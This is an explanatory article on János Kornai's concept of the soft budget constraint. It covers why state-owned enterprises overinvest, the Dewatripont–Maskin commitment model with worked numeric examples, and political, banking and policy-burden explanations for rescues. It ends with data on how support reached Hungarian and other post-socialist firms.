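# Soft budget constraints and overinvestment by state-owned enterprises

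## What a soft budget constraint is

A soft budget constraint is a spending limit that does not bind, because the organization expects others to cover its deficits. Under a hard budget constraint, an organization that cannot cover its costs must shrink or close. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term while studying Hungary's state-owned firms, which could lose money for years and continue operating. In his retrospective essay *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) dated the idea to 1976 and traced how its use spread from socialist firms to many other kinds of organization, including some in capitalist economies. Economists use the concept to explain, among other things, why state-backed firms invest in unprofitable projects.

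### Hungarian firms after the 1968 reform

From the late 1940s, Hungarian ministries ran most firms by command, setting output targets, allotting inputs and fixing prices. On 1 January 1968, the government replaced much of this system. It stopped giving firms compulsory production plans, almost stopped rationing inputs, and let buyers and sellers agree many prices between themselves. Firms also began to share investment decisions with the banks and the central authorities. Profit was meant to be the incentive, and workers received part of it on top of their wages.

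Kornai (1979), in *The Dilemmas of a Socialist Economy*, looked at the first ten years of Hungary's economic reform. Production had grown by 5 to 6 per cent a year and the shops were better stocked. But there had been practically no bankruptcies, and the state had not fully liquidated a single loss-making firm. When world market prices shot up, the budget "took over" the losses, as Hungarians put it, and weak and strong firms alike survived.

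Part of the motive was fairness, because workers at a firm that had inherited worn-out machines, or had to sell at a low price fixed by the state, saw no reason to earn less than people doing the same job elsewhere. Whatever the cause of its trouble, a firm could change its products and cut its costs, which meant sacrifice and might not work. Or it could send delegates to the ministry to complain, find political friends and ask for subsidies, tax relief and easy loans. Kornai observed that managers who had just gained autonomy under the reform went back under the authorities' patronage almost voluntarily.

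Kornai's *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System* reports that an average of 26 enterprises a year closed between 1976 and 1982, many of them for non-financial reasons.

Kornai and Matits (1984) tried to measure how much profit still mattered to firms that stayed open, using the balance sheets of all Hungarian state-owned firms, of which there were 1,636 in 1980. They compared each firm's "original" profit, which it would have earned that year if the state had neither taxed nor helped it, with its profit after all taxes and subsidies, both as a proportion of its assets. If the profit incentive had worked as the reformers intended, firms with high original profit would also have had high profit after taxes and subsidies. The correlation, which is 1 when two quantities move in step and 0 when they have no linear relation, was only 0.22 across all state firms in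 1980, and about zero in industry. Subsidies that year added up to 109 per cent of original profit, and taxes to 128 per cent. State farms were the exception, with a correlation of 0.73. Kornai and Matits thought this might be because cooperatives and private plots, which worked for profit, dominated Hungarian farming and influenced how state farms behaved.

Original profit does not measure efficiency because it depends on distorted prices. The correlations show what the state did with firms' money, whereas the budget constraint concerns what managers expected the state to do. Still, a manager who had watched this system for a few years had good reason to think the firm would survive a loss and would not keep a large profit for long.

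### Supporter, supported organization and softness

A soft budget constraint requires two parties, a supported organization and a supporter that may cover its deficits. Maskin, Kornai and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, call them the BC-organization and the S-organization, and find such pairs in many places besides the socialist firm and its ministry. A government may support a bank, a central government may support a municipality, and a conglomerate may support one of its divisions. Kornai, in *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe*, the Polish version of the 2014 essay, adds households and charities to the supported parties, and foundations, the International Monetary Fund and the European Union to the supporters. He also stresses that the two parties are unequal. The organization in trouble depends on the goodwill of a stronger one, so their relationship is closer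 to that of subject and ruler than to that of buyer and seller.

*The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) defines a budget constraint as softer when the subjective probability that outside assistance will cover excess spending is higher. Most later work starts from this definition. Softness in this sense is a probability, so a manager who sees a one-in-ten chance of a rescue faces a fairly hard constraint (0.1), and one who sees a nine-in-ten chance faces a very soft one (0.9). A rescue here means any act that keeps a failing organization going at someone else's cost, whether or not it involves a cash payment.

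The probability is subjective, so it can be mistaken. Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, describes the soft budget constraint as a belief held by the decision-maker, which shapes behaviour whether or not it is well founded.

The expectation of a bailout does more harm than the payment itself. Suppose two tram companies each end the year 10 million short, and the city covers both losses. The first expected no help and watched its costs all year, but an accident put it in the red. The second ordered trams it could not afford because it counted on the city to pay. The payments themselves only move money from taxpayers to the companies. The waste comes from the second company's order, which it placed months before the city paid, and the trams would have been just as bad a purchase if the city had refused.

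A single number for the likelihood of a rescue leaves out its terms. Guriev (2017), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, notes that when banks and companies were rescued after 2008, chief executives were fired and shareholders were wiped out, unlike in the classical socialist rescues. A chief executive who is sure that the bank will survive, but also sure of being fired, has reasons for caution that a Hungarian factory director in 1975 did not have. So it matters whose losses the rescue covers, as well as how likely it is.

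### Four things it is not

A soft budget constraint depends on the expectation of a bailout, though people often use the term for the bailout itself. A bailout that nobody foresaw cannot have influenced earlier decisions. If a flood destroys a ferry company's dock and the town unexpectedly pays for a new one, the company had still planned its spending assuming that fares would have to cover its costs. The bailout may, however, change the company's next plan.

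In 1996 the Hungarian state paid 4 billion forints to 38 hospitals in financial trouble. The number of hospitals in trouble fell, then rose again, and in 2002 the state paid 3.5 billion to 30 hospitals, including 16 it had bailed out in 1996. Of the 42 hospitals in trouble in mid-2002, none closed or merged until 2007, when five did. Kornai concludes that hospitals had built the next bailout into their plans and overspent accordingly. The pattern fits his conclusion, but hospitals whose ordinary funding was too low would also have fallen back into debt.

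A subsidy fixed in advance can leave the budget constraint hard. Suppose a government pays a railway 20 million a year to run a rural line that fares alone could never support. If the railway is certain that the sum will not grow, it has to manage on fares plus 20 million, so its constraint is hard even though the subsidy lets it spend more. The constraint is soft if the managers spend 25 million in the belief that the ministry will make up the difference. Vahabi (2001), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, however, cites the economist Szabó, who counted support granted before the financial period begins as "preliminary" softness and rescue after the event as "incremental" softness. Vahabi thinks that Kornai neglected the preliminary kind, which governments often grant to sectors they regard as strategic. Advance support does keep firms alive, as rescue does, but it is still useful to separate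 the two because a fixed grant does not grow when the firm overspends and so does not reward overspending.

Insurance is the closest comparison to a soft budget constraint, and Kornai himself used it. In the 1990s he described the state under pre-reform socialism as an insurer that covered every loss in full, which led to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. Maskin and colleagues nevertheless leave ordinary insurance out of the concept. A factory insured against fire pays a premium that rises with its risk, and its contract sets in advance what the insurer will cover and how much it will pay. Both insured and rescued factories can become careless, but a rescued factory has paid no price that reflects its risk, and no contract limits what it may ask for.

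A firm can use ordinary credit and still have a hard budget constraint. A bakery that borrows to buy an oven spends more than it takes in that year, but its constraint is hard if the bank lent in the expectation of repayment and will insist on it. To judge whether credit has gone soft, Kornai and Matits suggest checking whether the bank prefers the firms that promise the most profit or the ones in trouble, and how strictly it enforces the contract when a borrower falls behind.

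The distinction between sound and soft credit also answers a more radical objection, which Vahabi takes from the economist Szego. The objection is that firms under capitalism don't wait for savings before they invest but borrow money that banks create as they lend, so no firm has a hard budget constraint. Vahabi replies, drawing on Nicholas Kaldor, that banks still run out of borrowers who are likely to repay. Finance is soft when lenders keep lending whether or not borrowers are likely to repay.

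### State-owned enterprises and overinvestment

A state-owned enterprise is a firm that sells goods or services and that a government owns or controls. A national airline is one, but a tax office is not, because it sells nothing. In the planned economies, such firms made up most of industry. In a mixed economy, they operate beside private firms, and markets set most prices. Kornai studied Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, the first socialist countries to introduce markets, and judged that the soft budget constraint was present to a rather extreme degree in socialist economies and to a lesser degree in mixed ones. State ownership does not always bring a soft budget constraint, since a government can let a state-owned firm fail. A private firm can also have one, as when a bank is quite sure that no government would let it fail.

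Overinvestment means investment in projects whose expected total benefits are smaller than their full cost, including any part that supporters pay. Suppose a state steelmaker wants a new mill that costs 100 million and has expected benefits of 80 million, all of which go to the steelmaker. If the ministry ends up paying 40 million of the cost, the steelmaker can expect to gain 20 million, and the mill looks like a good investment on the steelmaker's own books. The country as a whole can expect to lose 20 million.

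Overinvestment is defined by the returns one could reasonably expect when a project began, so figures on the volume of investment cannot show whether a state-owned firm overinvests. A country rebuilding after a war may put a very large share of its income into roads, housing and machines and earn a good return on nearly all of it, while a firm that builds only one plant in ten years may have built one too many. A failed project does not prove overinvestment either, because it may have looked worthwhile at the start. Returns also include benefits that never appear as profit. A metro line, for example, may lose money every year and still be worth its cost to the city. Judging whether a firm overinvests therefore requires an estimate of what its projects return, and to whom.

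The same caution applies to Kornai's term "investment hunger", a firm's unlimited demand for investment when failure carries no penalty. The term describes the investment firms ask for, which they may not get.

### Disputes over the definition

Maskin and colleagues found that economists had no agreed definition of the soft budget constraint, a quarter of a century after Kornai's first lectures on it. Kornai's own usage had changed. In 1984 he and Matits counted it as softening when the state took the profits of successful firms, as well as when it helped failing ones, since both weaken the link between a firm's results and what happens to it. The 1986 definition mentions only outside help with excess spending. In *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory*, Kornai (1998) called the analysis a theory of exit, meaning how organizations come to an end or fail to. This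 narrower reading excludes much ordinary lobbying, such as a thriving carmaker pressing for a tariff when its survival is not at stake.

Vahabi made the most thorough criticism, arguing that wide use of the term had made economists careless about what a budget constraint is. He distinguished three meanings. For the economist Robert Clower, a budget constraint was a rule of rational planning: nobody plans to buy something without also planning how to pay for it. For Kornai, it was a fact about behaviour that holds in some institutions and not in others. In much of the later mathematical work, it became something the parties choose, each pursuing its own advantage.

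Vahabi prefers Kornai's meaning but thinks Kornai did not use it consistently. In writing about soft constraints, Kornai described what firms in real socialist economies did, but for hard ones he tended to describe an ideal competitive market in which supply and demand balance, and then measured socialist inefficiency against that ideal. Hard constraints do not guarantee such a market. As Clower and his co-author Axel Leijonhufvud had shown, every household and firm can keep within its means while large numbers of people are out of work. Vahabi would rather compare actual socialism with actual capitalism.

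The objection applies more to a common use of the concept than to its definition. "Hard" need only mean that an organization shrinks or closes if it cannot cover its costs from its own income. This does not imply that the economy around it is efficient, and a hard constraint can close a hospital or a railway that was worth keeping.

*Soft Budget Constraint Reconsidered* (Vahabi, 2014) added two criticisms. First, economists who treat the soft budget constraint as a matter between a firm and its rescuer overlook the redistribution of income across the whole economy, which is what the Hungarian balance sheets recorded. Second, explaining softness as the strategic behaviour of parties seeking their own profit separates the concept from the particular institutions in which Kornai found it. That is a real loss for anyone studying Hungary, but the strategic approach does address why a supporter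 who would gain by ruling out any rescue so often pays once the money has been spent, which Kornai's picture of a paternalistic state left largely unexplained.

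## Why supporters rescue after promising not to

Governments and banks often announce that they will not cover an organization's losses, and then cover them. The announcement makes sense at first, because an organization takes more care if it believes it won't be rescued. But by the time a loss appears, the organization has already made its decisions, and the supporter can only choose whether to let it close. Once the supporter has spent money, it does better by breaking its promise, which economists call a commitment problem.

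*The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship* (Schaffer, 1989) applies this idea to socialist planners and the enterprises under them. The planners first announce that loss-makers will get no help. The enterprise then decides how hard to work at keeping its costs down, and the planners see the result and choose what to do. If closing the enterprise would be worse for them than covering its loss, they will cover the loss, and an enterprise that can work this out in advance will ignore the announcement. This can happen even if the planners are neither kind nor confused, as long as they are free to decide again at the end.

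Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, point out that Schaffer's analysis does not explain why central planners should find it harder than lenders in a market economy to keep a promise not to rescue, since any lender might be tempted to break one.

### The Dewatripont–Maskin model

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, built a model to answer that question, and most later theory starts from it. In the model, a manager needs money from a bank to fund a project. A good project takes one round of funding to finish and earns more than it costs. A poor project takes two rounds and is not worth their combined cost. The manager knows from the start whether the project is good, but the bank knows only what share of projects are good.

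The manager applies, and the bank pays for the first round without being able to tell whether the project is good or poor. It finds out during that round. A good project is soon finished, and the bank collects its return. A poor project is only half-built and, in the basic model, worth nothing as it stands. The bank can write off its loan or lend the same amount again to finish the project. If it lends again, it also profits from supervising the manager, because closer supervision raises the chance that the finished project will be worth something. Supervision costs money, so the bank increases it until the added cost equals the added return.

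Let each round cost 1, and let *M* be the money the bank can expect from the finished project after paying for supervision. The bank refinances a poor project when

*M* > 1.

The first round does not enter into this comparison, because the bank cannot get that money back whatever it does. Now let *E* be the manager's private benefit from finishing, meaning what the manager gains apart from the financial return, such as perks, experience, reputation or money quietly diverted from the project. The project as a whole is a waste when

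*M* + *E* < 2.

Both conditions can easily hold at the same time. If *M* is 1.3 and *E* is 0.2, the second round returns more than it costs, but the two rounds together cost 2 and return only 1.5.

The bank in the model refinances because it disregards past spending, as textbooks recommend. People sometimes confuse this with the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of continuing with something because one has already spent so much on it.

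The bank's promise to stop after one round would have been worth keeping because a manager with a poor project who believed it would never apply. This holds in the case Dewatripont and Maskin concentrate on, where a manager gains from a finished project but loses from an abandoned one, for instance because of the effort that went into setting it up. In other cases the promise makes no difference. If even an abandoned project left the manager better off, the threat of closure would deter nobody, and if a finished one left the manager worse off, nobody with a poor project would apply anyway.

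A written contract that rules out a second round of funding does not solve the problem, because after the first round the bank and the manager would both rather continue and can agree to cancel it. Threats of punishment do not help much either. Dewatripont and Maskin note that a bank could hardly have a manager jailed if it needed that manager to finish the work.

Dewatripont and Maskin also consider an arrangement in which the bank signs the loan and then, before any money is spent, offers the manager a fee to hand it back. If the fee were slightly more than the private benefit of finishing a poor project, managers with poor projects would accept it, those with good ones would often refuse, and the bank would lose less than by funding the poor projects. Dewatripont and Maskin rule this out by assuming that there are also some hopeless projects, which the bank usually detects before spending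 anything. Offering the fee would undermine that check, because people with hopeless projects could apply just to collect it. A ministry that paid firms to withdraw their investment plans would plausibly have the same problem.

On this view, soft budget constraints are "normal", and a theory has to explain how some lenders avoid them. Dewatripont and Maskin propose that a second round of funding becomes less attractive when capital is spread among lenders who cannot observe each other's supervision.

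### A worked example

Suppose a state development bank funds projects in rounds of 100. A poor project that gets a second round returns 130 in money and gives its manager private benefits worth 20. If the bank liquidates the project after the first round, it gets 40 for the land and machines, and the manager ends up 10 worse off than if the project had never begun. Because the bank belongs to the state, it counts the manager's gains and losses as well as its own.

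| After the first 100 | Refinance | Liquidate |
|---|---|---|
| Money returned | 130 | 40 |
| Manager's private benefit | 20 | −10 |
| Cost of the second round | −100 | 0 |
| Total from this point on | 50 | 30 |
| Total including the first 100 | −50 | −70 |

Refinancing is better than liquidation by 20, so the bank refinances. The project as a whole loses 50, so everyone taken together would have been better off if it had never started.

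Let *c* be the cost of a round, *R* and *L* the money returned after refinancing and after liquidation, and *B* and *b* the manager's private benefit in each case. The bank refinances when *R* + *B* − *c* > *L* + *b*, and the project was not worth starting when *R* + *B* < 2*c*. Together, the two conditions are

*L* + *b* + *c* < *R* + *B* < 2*c*,

which here is 130 < 150 < 200. There is room between the two ends only if *L* + *b* is less than *c*, that is, if liquidation recovers less than the first round cost. A half-dug tunnel is therefore much more likely to get a second round than a fleet of lorries that the bank can resell. In the example, the bank would liquidate if the land and machines fetched more than 60.

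The manager has to decide whether to apply before knowing what the bank will do. Let *s* stand for softness. Applying brings 20 with probability *s* and −10 otherwise, so the expected gain, 20*s* − 10(1 − *s*), is positive when *s* is above one third. The bank can therefore keep poor projects away even if it sometimes rescues failing ones. If managers thought that it rescued one failing project in four, none with a poor project would apply.

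If the bank always refinances, every manager applies, and the bank must fund everyone or no one. Suppose a good project earns 70 after all costs and a poor one loses 50. If a share *g* of projects are good, funding everything earns 70*g* − 50(1 − *g*) per project on average, which is positive when *g* is more than 5/12. If eight of twelve projects are good, the bank gains 560 on the good ones and loses 200 on the poor ones. If only four are good, it would gain 280 and lose 400, so it does best to fund nothing, and the four good projects never happen. A promise that nobody believes can therefore cause too little investment as well as too much.

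The state bank refinances the project in this example because it cares about the manager. A bank that cared only about its own money would close the project, since it gets 40 from liquidation and clears 30 by refinancing. Economists who model planned economies have usually assumed that planners want what is best for society as a whole, as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner did when they defended market socialism in the 1930s. Dewatripont and Maskin show that this concern for society makes the problem worse, because a planner who cares about everyone has more reasons to continue a poor project.

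The economist David Li traced the same outcome to public ownership. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin 1996) describes his model, in which a private lender decides alone whether to refinance a project, but a project under public ownership gets a second round of funding if either the bank or the manager wants it. In the example, a bank interested only in money would save 10 by closing the project, but the manager would lose 30. The bank would have to pay the manager at least 30 to agree to the closure, so refinancing is cheaper. Li's rule is a strong assumption, since few socialist managers had a formal right to more money. Those who could bypass the bank and appeal to a ministry, as Hungarian managers did, perhaps had something close to that right.

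### Why toughness is rare

The example doesn't explain why a bank that expects to deal with many managers would still rescue poor projects. Liquidating a poor project costs the bank 20, and each poor project that never starts saves it 50. The bank should therefore accept the loss of 20 if it deters even one of them from starting a poor project. States and state banks deal with the same firms for decades, so they ought to be better placed than anyone to build a reputation for refusing rescues.

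Maskin admits that the models assume that reputation fails, and that it would be desirable to understand why. This is a large gap, because the Dewatripont–Maskin model shows why a supporter would rescue one firm if nothing else were at stake, but not why it keeps rescuing firms when others are watching.

Supporters may break their promises partly because a supporter is usually a group of people, and the person who decides on a rescue seldom suffers from its effect on other firms. A minister who lets a shipyard close is blamed immediately, but other shipyards may not behave better as a result until another minister is in office. A firm in trouble can also argue that its case is special, so helping it sets no precedent.

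### What the people who decide stand to gain

Kornai attributed these rescues to paternalism, meaning that the authorities felt responsible for the firms below them, somewhat as parents do for their children, and would not let them fail. Maskin adds ideology as another explanation. The socialist states of Eastern Europe had committed themselves to full employment and fairly equal incomes, and both goals were reasons to prop up failing firms. Maskin then sets ideology aside, invoking Marx to argue that it reflects the underlying economic structure and that a good explanation should be an economic one. That is a preference about theories, and ideology may still have mattered a good deal in practice.

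Politicians have more selfish reasons. A closure costs jobs, and the people who lose them can vote against the government or, where they can't vote, may protest. Maskin and Xu show that the Dewatripont–Maskin model can easily include such concerns by adding the value of the jobs to the return from refinancing. The bank that cared only about money preferred liquidation, which returned 40, to refinancing, which returned 30. A politician who values the saved jobs at 15 would put the return from refinancing at 45 and choose it instead.

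In 2006 Robinson and Torvik extended the political argument. In the basic model, poor projects get their first round of funding because the bank cannot recognize them. Robinson and Torvik assume that politicians can recognize them and may fund them anyway. If a candidate merely promises a group of business owners money after the election, the owners may not believe it, because the candidate could break the promise after winning. But if a project is already half-finished, the owners can see that the politician will have reason to pay for the rest, which gives them a reason to vote for the politician. The inability to refuse a rescue is therefore useful to the politician, who would not want to lose it. This also suggests that better information about projects would not be enough to end the practice.

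Corruption gives officials a more direct reason to rescue a firm. The manager in the worked example gains 30 from a rescue and would be willing to share some of that with whoever can arrange it. Unlike a politician who worries about jobs, an official who takes such payments gains nothing from the firm's recovery and may prefer that it need help every year.

Even an honest official may rescue a firm to hide a mistake. Guriev models a politician, a bureaucrat and a state-owned firm. The politician wants the firm to be productive but sees little of what happens there, and so pays the bureaucrat a bonus only if the firm succeeds. The bureaucrat looks into the firm, approves an investment and observes the result. If the investment fails, the public would gain from closing or selling the firm, since the failure suggests that its managers are not very good. But either step would reveal the loss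 and end the bureaucrat's chance of a bonus, so the bureaucrat puts in more money instead.

Suppose investing another 100 in the firm has a one-in-ten chance of returning 300 and otherwise returns nothing. The state can expect to lose 70. The bureaucrat gets a one-in-ten chance of a bonus instead of none, and risks nothing, because in Guriev's model no one can fine or jail a bureaucrat. The politician foresees this but still offers the bonus, because without it the bureaucrat would have no reason to examine the firm carefully before the first investment. A private lender might also be tempted to gamble, but would be risking its own money.

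Rescues can continue even when a government's leaders can keep their word, because the people who know that a firm has failed would suffer from saying so. Guriev shows that this happens only under some conditions, and uses it to explain why governments hold on to state-owned firms that private owners would run better. The economists Chong-En Bai and Yijiang Wang had made a similar argument about officials in a socialist economy twenty years earlier, but it relied on a politically weak government. Guriev instead assumes a government that is fully rational and can enforce its contracts.

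Finally, closing a firm can hurt people who have no part in the decision, such as its customers, its suppliers and nearby shops. These spillovers can make it worthwhile for society to rescue a failing firm, and a firm that knows this can exploit it. Maskin describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopoly can make an investment that lowers its costs but chooses not to. Suppose that a power company would earn 10 if it modernized, at no expense to itself, and would lose 5 if it did not. Suppose also that the government would pay up to 60 to keep it running, and that the company can usually get half of that by bargaining. If it stays inefficient, it gets a subsidy of 30 and loses 5, which leaves it with 25 instead of 10.

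Unlike the poor project, Segal's power company produces electricity worth having, and the government is right to want it. The waste lies in the modernization that never took place and in the taxes that pay for the subsidy. A rescue justified by its spillovers can therefore be part of a soft budget constraint, just as the rescue of a useless firm can.

### Banks that expect to be rescued

A bank that supports firms can itself depend on the state for survival, which changes how it treats failing borrowers. Guriev traces the study of such banks to Janet Mitchell's 1998 and 2001 papers on the transition economies, the formerly socialist countries then moving to markets. Mitchell studied passive banks, which renew the loans of borrowers who cannot pay instead of taking them to court. A bank that forecloses has to record a loss, and enough losses may show that it is insolvent, while a renewed loan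 still counts as an asset. Waiting is also less risky if the bank expects help from the state, which can hardly close every bank when many are in the same position.

Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland modeled how a bank can use its borrowers to get money out of the government. In their model, as Maskin and Xu summarize it, the government cares about society as a whole, pays whatever the bank lacks to refinance its failed projects, and cannot get this money back. Using the figures from the worked example, suppose that a bank interested only in money has ten failed projects, each of which would return 130 if another 100 were invested, or 40 in liquidation. If it had to use only its own money, it would liquidate them all. But if it has 300 in cash and the government provides the other 700 needed to refinance them, it ends up with 1,300. Liquidation would have left it with its 300 plus another 400.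 The government agrees to pay because, counting the managers' private benefits, refinancing is better for society by 20 per project.

A richer bank with 950 in cash would liquidate instead, because it could get only 50 from the government and would end up with 1,300 by refinancing and 1,350 by liquidating. Liquidating becomes the better choice once a bank has more than 900 in cash. Banks with little cash therefore keep the largest number of failing firms alive, and they have little cash because so many of their earlier loans went bad.

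A policy of dismissing the managers of failed banks can soften the budget constraints of the banks' borrowers. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton and Steven Fries, which Maskin and Xu also describe, a manager who expects to lose the job when the state steps in hides bad loans by renewing them. A manager who expects to stay is instead too quick to liquidate firms and exaggerates how much money the bank needs.

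This can happen even when the state does not own the banks. Guriev notes that Japanese banks renewed loans to inefficient "zombie" firms because they did not want to write the loans off while the central bank was watching their bad debts. The zombies stayed in business and kept more efficient rivals out of their markets. Guriev suggests that the government had a stake in the banks even where it held no shares, because the authorities were likely to rescue them.

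### Rival explanations

Apart from paternalism and simple bribery, all the explanations so far depend on someone who would have liked to rule out rescue beforehand, or who gains because nobody can. Some economists explain the same rescues without assuming that anyone broke a promise.

**Politicians pay for jobs.** Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny see subsidies as the price politicians pay for employment. In Maskin's simplified version of their model, a firm earns 100 with a lean workforce and 60 with a large one. A politician values the extra jobs at 50, but each 1 paid to the manager costs the politician 2, because taxes do damage and bribery laws are awkward to get around. If the state owns 90 per cent of the firm and the manager owns the rest, the large workforce costs the state 36 in profit and the manager 4. Compensating the manager costs the politician 8, so the politician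 gains 6 after subtracting both the 36 and the 8 from 50, and the deal goes ahead. If the state owns only 10 per cent, it loses 4 in profit, but compensating the manager for the other 36 costs the politician 72. The total of 76 is more than the jobs are worth to the politician, so there is no deal.

This model explains well why firms in which the state has a large stake employ too many people and receive subsidies for it. It explains soft budget constraints less well. Everything in the model happens at once, so the manager has no earlier decision that the hope of rescue could distort. A payment agreed in advance for keeping workers on can leave the budget constraint hard, as any fixed grant can. The model also fits the history badly. When the government both owns and controls a firm, it can order the large workforce without paying anyone for it, and Maskin concludes that there is then no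 soft budget constraint. Kornai, however, found the softest constraints in industry that the state fully owned and controlled.

**The state pays for duties it has imposed.** Tan and Lin (1999), in *Policy Burdens, Accountability, and the Soft Budget Constraint*, note that governments ask state-owned firms to do things no private owner would, such as keeping surplus workers, paying generous pensions, or building up an industry in which the country has no advantage. These policy burdens cause losses, and a government can hardly refuse to cover a loss it caused. But it cannot tell how much of the loss its policies caused. If the burdens cost a steelworks 30 and bad management costs it another 20, the managers will blame the burdens for all 50, and the ministry does not know enough to contradict them.

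This explanation fits well with the Hungarian complaints about worn-out machines and fixed prices. Unlike the other theories, it implies that a government could harden its firms' budgets by removing the duties it imposes on them. *Policy Burden, Privatization and the Soft Budget Constraint* (Lin and Li, 2008) extends the argument to privatization. Selling a firm does not help if the new owner must still carry out those duties, because the new owner can then use the same excuse.

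Policy burdens cannot be the whole explanation, however. Maskin and Xu's examples of softness in market economies include American mortgage lenders known as savings and loan associations, and Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose rescue the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged in 1998. The hedge fund had no surplus workers to keep on for the government. The policy-burden theory also depends on a commitment problem. If the ministry could estimate the burdens at 30, pay 30 and then refuse all further requests, the steelworks would bear the cost of its own mistakes, even if the estimate were somewhat wrong. The managers' excuse works only because they expect the ministry to give in. It seems that policy burdens make it hard for the ministry to refuse, and that managers count on this because the ministry cannot commit to refusing.

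Soviet-type planners used the method of material balances. For each important product, they listed the sources and users in a table and adjusted the figures until supply matched use. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40*, a 2021 article, argues that this method explains rescue better than Kornai's paternalism does. Planners who worked this way could not let an enterprise close merely because it lost money, since others depended on its output. Suppose that one plant makes the bearings for three tractor factories. If it closes, the factories miss their targets, farms go without tractors, and the planners have to redo their tables. Because prices were distorted, a loss was also poor evidence of waste.

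This explanation is quite convincing for the Soviet Union. Nearly every firm there resembled Segal's power company, an extreme case of spillovers, which explains why rescue was close to automatic. The explanation fits Hungary after 1968 less well, because the state had given up most of this planning but still did not liquidate loss-making firms. Old habits may have played a part, and a firm that is the only maker of bearings is difficult to replace with or without a plan. Still, if material balances had been the main cause, one would expect at least a few loss-making firms to have disappeared.

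The Dewatripont–Maskin model explains Hungary's experience better. Maskin and Xu conclude from it that neither giving up central planning nor making state-owned firms compete for customers will harden the firms' budgets if the financial system still has one centre that can always provide a second round of funding. Hungary's reform changed how firms bought and sold much more than it changed who could pay for their losses.

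Soviet technology offers further, though weaker, evidence. Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu reasoned that a state which cannot stop bad research projects later will try to weed them out with committees and expert reviews before they start. This should work when the science is well understood and fail when it is new. Maskin and Xu report that the Soviet Union used such reviews intensively and did well in aerospace, which rested on established physics, but badly in computers, which did not. The theory predicts this pattern, but the Soviet government may also have cared more about rockets than computers.

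## How support reaches a firm and what can stop it

A government can keep a loss-making firm open without paying it a subsidy. Kornai reduced financial discipline to four rules: buyers pay for what they buy, borrowers repay their loans, taxpayers pay their taxes, and firms cover their costs from their revenue. A firm can survive its losses by breaking any of these rules if others let it, and when a government starts enforcing one, the firm can try breaking another.

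### Channels of support

Subsidies are the easiest form of support to find because they appear as spending in the state budget. Tax relief costs the treasury just as much but appears only as lower revenue. Either softens the budget constraint if it grows with the firm's losses.

A firm can also stop paying its taxes. If the tax office doesn't pursue it, the arrears work like a loan that no minister had to approve. Credit from a state bank can hide the cost for longer, because the bank can keep renewing bad loans until the bank itself needs rescuing.

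Other channels bypass the state's accounts. A firm that doesn't pay for goods it has received is in effect borrowing from its supplier, which Kornai calls forced credit. The supplier may then fail to pay its own suppliers, and the debts spread from firm to firm. Import protection puts the cost on customers. If a government restricts steel imports to save a failing steelworks, the steelworks can raise its prices, and carmakers and builders cover its losses.

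Djankov and Murrell (2002), in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, brought together more than a hundred studies of how firms in the formerly socialist countries adapted to markets. In the studies they reviewed, the main channel differed from country to country:

| Country | Main channel in the 1990s |
|---|---|
| Romania, Bulgaria | Loans from state banks |
| Poland (1993) | Unpaid taxes and social security contributions |
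| Russia | Tax exemptions granted by local governments |
| Kazakhstan, Lithuania | Subsidies from the central government |

By the middle of the decade, state banks were also the main source of support for loss-making firms in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Slovenia. All three countries, along with Romania and Bulgaria, had significant or severe banking crises before the decade ended. Djankov and Murrell think the banks' support for these firms and the crises were connected.

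### How support moved in Hungary

Hungary cut its subsidies from 12 per cent of national income to under 3 per cent as it left socialism. Meanwhile the bills that firms left unpaid grew rapidly. The central bank's figures, which Kornai reproduces, count only debts of more than 25 million forints:

| Date | Firms owed money | Unpaid bills (billion forints) |
|---|---|---|
| December 1987 | 82 | 14.0 |
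| December 1989 | 314 | 72.8 |
| November 1991 | 1,017 | 159.8 |
| April 1992 | 1,143 | 197.0 |
| December 1992 | 642 | 104.0 |
| December 1993 | 638 | 99.0 |

In 1990 firms' unpaid bills to their suppliers came to 63 per cent of all bank lending to enterprises, and a year later to 132 per cent. By then, firms that had lost their subsidies were in effect borrowing more from their suppliers than from the banks. The suppliers presented themselves as innocent victims and asked the state to step in. Kornai had little sympathy, because a supplier in a market economy is supposed to check that a customer can pay before delivering.

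Unpaid bills fell after a wave of bankruptcies. A new law obliged managers to file for bankruptcy once their firm clearly could not meet its payments, and creditors who lost money because a manager failed to file could sue that manager personally. Hungarians called this the "harakiri clause". Courts announced 526 liquidations in 1991 and 2,227 in 1992, and the total of unpaid bills fell by almost half between April and December 1992. Kornai took the fall as a sign that the bankruptcies were working.

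The figures suggest that support moved from the budget to suppliers, but they don't prove it. Prices were still rising by 23 per cent a year in 1992, which by itself inflates debts, and Hungarian firms had just lost their markets in the Soviet bloc. Unpaid bills had also risen from 5 to 38 billion forints between 1981 and 1984 and then fallen back, while the state was still paying large subsidies. According to Djankov and Murrell, a 1998 study by Mark Schaffer found that trade credit was not a source of soft budgets in Hungary or Poland.

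The disagreement partly depends on why suppliers kept delivering to customers who didn't pay. If a supplier misjudged its customer and bore the loss, it made an ordinary business mistake. If it delivered because it expected the state to settle everyone's debts, the unpaid bill was a channel of support. The two cases cannot be separated in Kornai's totals. In Vietnam, private suppliers stopped extending credit to customers who were two months behind on payment, which suggests the suppliers didn't expect anyone to help them.

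### Measuring softness

The softness of a budget constraint depends on what managers expect in the future, so it does not appear in a firm's accounts. Djankov and Murrell require a measure of softness to capture managers' expectations rather than current government payments, and to concern help that would come if the firm were in trouble.

The amount of support a firm receives meets neither requirement. A shipyard with full order books may have received nothing for ten years, though its director is certain that the ministry would pay for any loss. Another may have received a large sum last year but expect no more because the government that paid it has since lost office. John Earle and Saul Estrin counted more kinds of support than most. For about 300 Russian firms, they added together federal and local subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit, trade privileges and tax arrears, so a shift from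 one channel to another would not mislead them. But their total included subsidies that compensated firms for price controls, and profitable firms could receive those subsidies too.

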